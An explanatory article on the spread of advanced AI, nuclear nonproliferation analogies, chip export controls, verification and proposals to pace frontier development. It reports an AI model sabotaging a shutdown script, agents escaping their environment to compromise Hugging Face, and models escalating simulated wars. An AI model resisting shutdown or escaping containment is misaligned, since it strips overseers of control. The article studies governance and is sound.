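# The proliferation of advanced AI and measured approaches by states

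## What it means for advanced AI to proliferate

The proliferation of advanced AI is the spread of the most capable AI, or the means to build it, to more states, companies and armed groups. Advanced AI includes the best current general-purpose models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and military systems built on those models or with comparable methods. The word "proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, as do many of the ideas officials and scholars use to debate who should have AI, but these ideas apply only partly to AI.

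In nuclear policy, "proliferation" has two senses. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, calls the spread of nuclear weapons to countries without them "horizontal" proliferation, and the improvement of existing stockpiles "vertical" proliferation. The journal Russia in Global Affairs also counts a simple build-up by the leading nuclear states as vertical proliferation. One kind can encourage the other. Richard Haass, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, attributed public pressure for a South Korean bomb to the threat from North Korea's arsenal.

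The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* restricts horizontal proliferation more than vertical proliferation. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons, while other states promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. All parties keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. On vertical proliferation, they must only negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. There is no comparable test for whether a state has advanced AI, because no event like a detonation marks its acquisition, capability comes in degrees, and a leading system may be free to download a year later.

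AI proliferates when more actors come to hold a given capability or when existing holders gain more of it. The word "proliferation" alone usually means the spread to more holders, and nonproliferation is policy that tries to stop or slow that spread. A policy aimed at one kind of proliferation may do nothing about the other. Export controls, which require a licence to send a good or give access to a technology abroad, slow new holders but leave the exporting state free to advance. Both kinds of proliferation are happening at once, as computing power concentrates while models spread. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Over much of the same period, freely downloadable models narrowed the gap with the leading closed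 ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Five things that can spread

A government that wants advanced AI can buy chips and train a model, download someone else's, learn the methods, rent access, or buy a finished weapon. Outsiders can do much more about some of these routes than others.

| What spreads | Can outsiders count it? | Can a state block it? | Can the supplier take it back? |
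|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly, from sales and customs records | Partly; smugglers get through | Rarely |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Not once copies circulate | Only before release or theft | No |
| Methods and data | No | Partly, through secrecy | No |
| Access through a paid service | The provider can | Yes, customer by customer | Yes, though not what the customer has already learned |
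| Finished military systems | The hardware, yes; the software inside, hardly | Partly, through arms-export licences | Rarely |

Controls began with chips because chips are physical objects. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A separate Epoch AI count, by owner, gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Any such count is uncertain for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's computing power. The range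 is wide largely because the share of smuggling that is detected is unknown. A more than fivefold range would be useless in accounting for plutonium, but it is enough to show a government that chip smuggling is large.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies people download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can also remove the safeguards of such a model more easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that states share the problem of its misuse, since the model and its risks cross borders. Keeping weights private helps only as long as nobody steals them, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) doubts that company security would stop a well-funded state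 from doing so.

The same work offers somewhat more hope about methods and data. If the leading companies neither publish nor leak, outsiders have only what the open research community can work out, perhaps several months later. But that barrier weakens over time. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms need less hardware, and knowledge spreads. A control can therefore become less effective even if the rule doesn't change.

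Paid access is the one item in the table that a supplier can switch off. The provider runs the model on its own computers, can see what customers ask of it and can close an account. But it cannot undo distillation, in which a customer trains another model on the first model's outputs to copy part of its ability. Customers can also rent computing power. As Epoch AI notes, American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and to sanctions screening, so these customers can remotely use chips that cannot legally be exported to China.

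Drones can be photographed and counted, which makes finished military systems look like the most traditional case of proliferation, but counting them does little to show whether a human still chooses the target. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that autonomous attack drones are already hard to tell from peaceful ones.

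### What the nuclear comparison teaches, and where it fails

Nuclear inspection relies on material staying in place. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how inspectors visit declared sites, install seals and cameras, and review operating records. This system still largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. Advanced AI is harder to track because copying a model's weights leaves the developer's copy intact, whereas a state that gives away a kilogram of enriched uranium has a kilogram less, which an audit can reveal.

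Private companies build advanced AI, whereas governments ran the first atomic bomb projects. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that these companies can now alter global security faster than states can write rules.

AI is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends. Nuclear technology is too, so dual use alone cannot be the obstacle to arms control. Vaynman and Volpe argue that what matters is whether outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept inspections. To inspect an AI model properly, they might need its algorithms, its training data and details of where it is in use, which could expose both military weaknesses and industrial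 secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and deep integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a large AI training cluster is an industrial site, with power lines, cooling and thousands of chips from a concentrated supply chain, so an outsider can find it. Inspecting it is harder, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes, and a monitor who checks one use will learn about the others.

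*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works rarely recommend copying a nuclear institution whole, and the familiar proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, receives heavy criticism in them. Critics object that software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI moves faster than institutions do, private firms play a leading part, and no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons in 1945.

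The nuclear lessons that still apply to AI are mostly warnings. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord, one of the scholars in the review, infers that rivals would stay close behind even an AI project with wartime security. A developer who counts on a secret lead to leave time for safety work may therefore not get that time. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the war to place dangerous nuclear activities under international control, is another warning. On one reading in Hatz, Moscow rejected it as a way to lock in American dominance, and the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from stopping further spread. That treaty is now losing legitimacy, which *The global nuclear order and the crisis of the nuclear non-proliferation regime* blames mainly on its unequal division between states with the bomb and states without.

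The most practical idea borrowed from nuclear governance is to treat chips like fissile material, as a scarce input that a regime can guard. The idea is good but incomplete. Chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and a single release of model weights gives the finished product to people who could never have trained it, which has no close nuclear equivalent. The comparison's popularity is weak evidence for or against it, because Hatz included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear domain, which tilts the sample towards scholars who already thought the comparison worthwhile.

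### The actors

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind and make the best open-weight models.

Most of the argument is about the United States and China, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two races, one between the superpowers and another among a handful of companies. The companies have their own interests and decide what to release and when. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic urging its rivals towards a form of AI arms control. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field, adds chip suppliers, cloud providers and standard-setting bodies to the list of those with some control over the technology.

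Middle powers, such as France or India, have money, researchers and some industry, but cannot match either leader. Many are investing in AI computing. According to Epoch AI, around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls "sovereign AI", computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Companies rather than states seem to own most of the equipment, however. States without an AI industry rent or download what others make and have to accept the consequences, which Shaw and colleagues see as a reason to give them a part in shaping the rules.

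Armed groups are the least capable actors but cause a disproportionate share of the worry. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will upset nuclear deterrence between great powers and is more concerned that it could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* stresses that no provider monitors a group that runs a model on its own machines. Such a group also has no territory against which a state could threaten to retaliate.

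### What a measured approach would change

A measured approach means developing and deploying AI in tested stages, under limits agreed with the other actors concerned. Agreeing on limits matters as much as testing, because a company that tests carefully without consulting anyone is prudent but gives its rivals no reason to do the same.

Daley examines a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power and allow monitoring of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a stricter agreement that caps computer code at 5% of the training data and requires the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability.

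Testers would look for the worst a hostile user could do with a model, including, for open-weight models, after deliberately retraining it. Some of this already happens. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing the international safety report, states that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks for their most capable models more than doubled during 2025. However, these frameworks are promises that companies write themselves and can change.

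At release, a developer would widen access in steps, first to a few users and then to the public, and release the weights last, if at all. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where someone can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. One possible measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This measure is sensible, but each release in a long series could add little enough risk to pass, even if the combined increase were large.

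Military fielding is the last stage and the hardest to reverse. Before fielding a system, armed forces would test it in realistic conditions and settle which decisions stay with people. Shaw and colleagues report principles from a 2026 conference on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, including meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also propose running military AI on distinct hardware or under distinct safety protocols, so that others can recognise it.

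Views on how to handle the spread of advanced AI fall into four positions. Supporters of careful management want staged development under rules that every relevant actor, including rivals, has helped to write. Those who want to keep a lead see AI as an instrument in the contest between Washington and Beijing over world order, much as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes it, and want to deny rivals the best systems. Advocates of wide access want to share models broadly while building defences against misuse. They argue, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* does, that restriction can damage the safety it is supposed to protect. Supporters of prohibition want treaties that ban certain technologies, such as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)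 proposes prohibiting AI that surpasses human intelligence until developers can build it safely.

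## The case for careful management that includes every relevant actor

Supporters of careful management seldom lay their argument out step by step. It runs roughly like this:

1. Some harms from advanced AI cross borders, whoever causes them.
2. Competition shortens testing.
3. An actor outside an agreement has no reason to comply with it, and can supply others.
4. So everyone who can build advanced AI, release it or suffer harm from it should help to set the limits on its pace and use.

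### How well the premises hold

The claim that AI risks cross borders is the easiest to defend. Researchers at the University of Toronto used a cheap open-source AI tool to build a computer worm that adapts its hacking strategy as it moves from device to device, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. They built it in a laboratory, but a similar worm on the open internet could reach machines in any country.

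AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) distinguish misuse from accidents, where a system's intended use has unintended effects, and from structural risks, meaning unintended damage to society at large. For instance, a company that publishes a capable general-purpose model may change how states compete in military technology without having any military purpose.

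Still, the premise covers only some harms. A government that uses AI to watch its own population, for example, does most of the damage at home. The argument therefore supports shared rules on engineered pathogens or self-spreading malware much better than it supports shared rules on AI in general.

The evidence that competition shortens testing is mostly testimony from people who are competing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had made enough progress on monitoring and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Small and medium-sized firms told the SIPRI researchers that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear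 Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that the industry has often not restricted its own commercially valuable models.

These witnesses are well placed, but none of them estimates how much testing is lost because of rivals. Companies also sometimes hold back even when rivals are close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The facts better fit a weaker premise, that competition gives companies more to lose by holding back and each company decides for itself whether to accept that loss. Formal models of racing can be used to study how far a rival's restraint would change that decision.

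An outsider may also have its own reasons to comply. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic holds that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it. The company thinks this may be possible because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too. If so, China has a reason for restraint even if it is excluded from negotiations. Exclusion does remove an outsider's reason to accept limits that burden it and mainly protect others.

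The worry about supply is harder to answer. If one actor outside an agreement publishes a model's weights, everyone can get them. Bringing that actor into the agreement may not help if it signs and then cheats. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to do this.

### Who counts as relevant, and the problem of the veto

Even if we accept the premises, which actors are relevant depends on the limit. A pause in the most advanced development requires cooperation only from the laboratories at or near the frontier and the governments that oversee them. Keeping models that can help design a pathogen off the internet requires cooperation from everyone able to train such a model or retrain a published one. Each added party also makes an agreement harder to achieve. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*,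 treat the number of countries an agreement needs as one of the factors that determine whether arms control is feasible.

States that can only suffer harm from advanced AI have no models to withhold, so the premises about competition and supply give no reason to include them in managing it. The reason has to be fairness, or the practical point that states tend to stop respecting rules they had no part in making. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty's loss of legitimacy is some evidence of that tendency.

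Another objection to including every relevant actor is that the least willing one gets a veto. This objection is strongest where talks run on consensus, as the UN talks on autonomous weapons do. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) answers it with the example of the Oslo Process, which a group of states began in 2007 after talks on cluster munitions had stalled in the same UN forum. The states committed to a shared goal before negotiating and set a two-year deadline. They let civil society groups take part and allowed voting, so that no single state could block the result. The process produced a convention with 111 signatories.

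The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly. Wan and colleagues nevertheless credit the convention with damaging the reputations of those who use them, and recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. That seems a reasonable bet for a weapon whose use leaves wreckage and victims. It would do much less to limit the spread of model weights, because the United States and China have the strongest AI industries, and either could supply the rest of the world.

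Supporters of careful management therefore have to either drop the veto and lose some of the most important actors, or keep those actors and accept whatever terms the most reluctant will sign. The least bad answer is probably to have different members for different limits, and to begin with limits that reluctant states have their own reasons to accept. Signing an agreement would not achieve much by itself. Of the 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 that Wan and colleagues examined, nearly 40% provide for no oversight.

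### What the position asks of each actor

**States** need to test military systems before fielding them, and they face specific demands over nuclear weapons. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) drew up seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* after more than 100 experts met in California in April 2026. Under these principles, people must be able to review and override an AI system's output even under severe time pressure, and both civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI that supports nuclear decisions. States should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only once they have been shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use.

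The requirement to show a decrease in risk rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy, but it is very hard to meet. Nuclear use in war is so rare that there is no baseline rate to measure an improvement against, so in practice the standard would rest on expert judgement and exercises.

Notifying rivals of incidents is a less demanding step. It is a voluntary confidence-building measure that makes misreading less likely without limiting what anyone can build. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control proper, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Confidence-building measures suit such a period because a state can report an accident before it has decided which limits it would accept.

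In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulating civilian AI models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw any model that failed. A national regulator would cover only the models within its jurisdiction, so each country would need its own or have to trust another's.

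Shaw and colleagues call on **companies** to weigh security risks when deciding whether and how to release a model. They argue that the design of AI tools may be reaching the point where it shapes world order as much as users' choices do, and that a laboratory's release decisions can directly affect the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They therefore want laboratories to take part in arms control alongside states. Under what they call anticipatory arms control, governments, AI firms, security experts and scholars concerned with human survival would shape the technology together while its course can still be changed.

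States have mostly controlled weapons only after at least one side had them, which is a discouraging precedent for controlling advanced AI early. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) attributes this delay to secrecy, which states use to keep a new technology from leaking but which also prevents each side from judging the other's progress. By the time the leading state learns that others are following, the technology is usually already emerging. AI companies are more open than weapons laboratories, since they sell their products and publish test scores, but they do not reveal everything. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, stronger than the one it had just launched, had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

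Berke and colleagues propose that developers assess a model's capabilities before release, consider whether it makes it easier to acquire or use a weapon, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. For open-weight models, *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum because companies notice new capabilities first, while specialists in weapons and conflict can judge whether those capabilities matter.

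The companies have begun to hire such specialists. Anthropic advertised for people with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence to help spot misuse of its models, and OpenAI reportedly sought someone for a near-identical job. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* objects that these people do work close to weapons control for employers who answer to boards rather than treaties. A forum with outside members would partly meet that objection, provided the companies could not simply ignore its advice.

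SIPRI calls this kind of care responsible innovation, a set of practices that help developers identify and reduce the risks of their work, including risks they would not usually consider. Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts at events from 2022 to 2025. They found that companies with the most advanced models routinely take measures against misuse, but do so inconsistently and with varying openness about their methods. Smaller firms felt far less equipped to take such measures.

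Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance will not be enough because managing AI risk is a collective action problem, in which a careful firm pays for precautions that benefit everyone. They want governments to enforce minimum standards across the industry, provide public testing facilities, and help smaller companies. They also believe that systematic responsible innovation could prevent or mitigate most of the risks they describe. That seems optimistic for structural risks, because even if a company makes every product decision well, its success can speed up military competition between two governments.

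**AI researchers** must take a leading part in developing the new diplomacy and technical methods that arms control needs for military AI, according to Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and write in a personal capacity. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its existing methods are not ready for the risks military AI already presents.

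Fujimoto and Benz's best illustration is from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could distinguish the two with an instrument that measured neutrons, but no comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz also cite war-game simulations in which language models escalated conflicts, occasionally to nuclear strikes. Those experiments tested models that are now old in a simulated world, so they are more useful as a reason to test current systems than as a forecast of what those systems would do.

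Whether researchers should lead depends on what is holding arms control back. If the problem is a lack of tools, the people who understand the models are the obvious choice to build them. Wan and colleagues instead blame a lack of political will. The major powers that blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. Better tools would not change those governments' minds, but would make it harder for them to refuse on the grounds that compliance cannot be checked.

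**States without an AI industry** get the vaguest instructions. They would accept limits on access to dangerous capabilities. In return, Berke and colleagues want AI's benefits to reach all of humanity, and want every restriction to come with efforts to reduce states' incentives to seek the capability. They do not say who would pay for this. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that international organisations help countries pool resources for testing, and note that most guidance on responsible AI is in English. These states can also start negotiating without the great powers, as the Oslo group did.

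### The companies' turn towards pacing

In the summer of 2026, some of the companies that would be subject to such limits began asking for them. Amodei had earlier dismissed even substantially slowing the technology as untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* on 4 June that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude remained well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue, and Favaro and Clark did not think full self-improvement was inevitable.

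Anthropic expected to slow down or stop development if other developers at or near the front did the same in a way that everyone could verify. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, after agreeing what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would adjudicate. The company could have paused alone at once, but argued that this would achieve much less because it would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing. Its firm commitments were to research the systems a credible pause would need, to convene governments, other companies and civil society, and to publish the results.

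OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, arguing that democratic governments had to set the rules and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The two positions are closer than they sound, because companies in different countries could hardly enforce a pause on one another without their governments, and Amodei's essay that month asked for binding regulation.

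In July, employees of rival AI companies jointly asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

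The request is modest. It concerns the means of slowing down and leaves open whether anyone should use them. This probably helps explain how staff from so many competing companies could sign it. It also places no demands on the signatories' employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, noticed this gap and added in a personal comment that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

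Events then made the subject more urgent. OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models. Anthropic also had incidents that summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this a real reversal. Amodei's reasons were that self-improvement was now under way across the industry and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do in a group.

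Amodei's plan has three steps, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes:

- Leading companies give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops.
- Those companies, with help from the US and other democratic governments, agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

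The ladder of agreements in the last step partly addresses the veto problem, because a government that refuses the speed limit can still accept the ban on biological weapons. Amodei argues that even the speed limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage for either side, since both would only slow from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That holds only if both sides slow by similar amounts and can tell that they have.

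Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators at once, and Nolan (2026) describes their access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the arrangement a "great idea" and promised to do the same. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI competes with both companies, agreed that development needed to slow.

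Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only the first of Amodei's steps is a commitment, and the others are requests. Companies had therefore promised to let outsiders watch, but the slower pace still depended on others. Outside observation is still valuable because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

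Sceptics ask what the companies stand to gain. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June proposal. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the same question about the September warnings. A pause would benefit the leading developers by preserving their position. Testing rules could also favour large companies, since the SIPRI consultations found that smaller ones are less equipped to comply.

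Timing cannot settle whether a company is sincere, because a sincere company and a cynical one might both speak up just before a share sale. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, which at least meant giving something up. Lobbying is better evidence, and it complicates the objection. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If audits mainly protected incumbents, an incumbent would have little reason to fight them. Such lobbying fits better with a company that wants limits, but only ones it can help design. The remedy is to consult the companies without letting them write the rules, and to use public money for testing that small firms cannot afford.

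The White House objected on different grounds. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. President Trump also pushed back against calls to slow down. Anthropic and the administration agreed that an American pause would be a mistake if China ignored it. But Bessent assumed China would not accept verifiable limits, while Anthropic concluded that someone should find out whether it would.

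## The case for keeping a lead and denying the technology to rivals

Bessent's refusal to pause unless China does rests on an argument older than AI. A state that stays ahead can set the terms for everyone else, but if it accepts limits, it has to trust its rival to keep them too. People who hold this view usually add that governments should keep dangerous capabilities away from rivals and armed groups. Denial also helps a lead last longer, because rivals can't catch up by buying or stealing the technology. But some careful advocates of denial think that trying to win a permanent lead would be a disaster.

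### Limits that bind only the side that obeys

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that a treaty limiting AI would slow the United States but not China. The treaty would be enforceable under American law, and American companies would mostly comply. In China, they say, politics comes before law, and the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers carried on. They also argue that China has more to gain from slowing everyone else down because it trails in general-purpose models and the hardware that runs them. They interpret Beijing's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization in light of that incentive.

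Those who favour denying the technology to rivals point out that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union had a very poor record of complying with arms control. A state that honours a treaty can also fall behind in knowledge, because it stops working on the forbidden weapon while a violator continues. Under the "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, states shared nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes.

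Dodge and Hochberg therefore want Washington to give up on AI treaties and concentrate on inputs: chips, chipmaking machines, chip designs and skilled people. The United States and its allies control many of these. Under the proposal, the United States would deny them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as broadly as possible, and develop its own AI as fast as it could. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

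The legal asymmetry is a good reason to refuse any agreement that rests on trust, but a much weaker reason to refuse one whose breaches the other side could detect and respond to. Dodge and Hochberg think verification is almost impossible for AI, and their case depends on that at least as much as on Chinese intentions. Their Versailles example shows a problem other than verification, since by their own account the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. Export controls also require the will to enforce them, and Dodge and Hochberg concede that nobody polices today's chokepoints rigorously enough.

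A lead also does not protect the leader from its own systems. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such models is very important. The result is surely also a reason to hesitate before rushing to build stronger ones.

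### Whether a faster race could be a steadier one

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes a less hostile argument for moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions.

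Kreps's reasoning follows the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state arms itself for defence, others often cannot tell that its purpose is defensive, so they assume the worst and arm too. Kreps sees this in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI makes a rival's position harder to judge because there are no missiles to count. Getting through the uncertain period quickly would leave less time for a fatal mistake. AGI might then help leaders avoid mistakes, for example by forecasting how an adversary would interpret a blockade. Even rivals running separate systems might arrive at similar forecasts.

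All this depends on openness, because Kreps assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of a rival's progress. She admits that a state that discloses these things while its rival hides them could lose out, but hopes that small, checkable steps would avoid this problem.

So Kreps's argument does not fit well with racing in secret, which would leave rivals just as uncertain and give them less time to find out the truth. She also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and there would be less to gain from hurrying through the uncertain period if it were going to be shorter anyway.

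Miles Brundage takes the opposite side in the same collection. He notes that outside testers now typically get a few days or weeks with a model before release, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model for many months. He attributes the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Brundage is worried about systems failing and Kreps about governments misreading each other, so she could still be right even if a faster race did lead to failures.

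### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for denial. It is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They first reject three other strategies. Lifting all restrictions would give terrorists dangerous tools. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check compliance. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

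A state that sprints towards superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate every other state. Either prospect gives its rivals a reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and that threat gives the state a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

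A state could move up a ladder of attacks, first spying on developers, then secretly degrading a training run, then openly hacking a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres come near the top, and the authors think they would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would not solve the defender's problem, since construction could take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, the authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

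The nuclear comparison makes MAIM sound safer than it is. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a missile launch, which is unmistakable, while MAIM requires a state to strike first, using its intelligence to judge whether a rival's project is dangerous. Karl Mueller, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Inspection would help, but a state that can inspect a rival's data centres well enough to know when to sabotage them can probably also verify an arms control treaty.

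**Nonproliferation.** This part is aimed at what the authors call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It has three layers:

- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there. The chips could help. By measuring signal delays, a chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and it could shut down if somebody moved it across a forbidden border.
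- *Information security* means protecting weights and research ideas from terrorists and disloyal employees. It includes one international rule, a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists.
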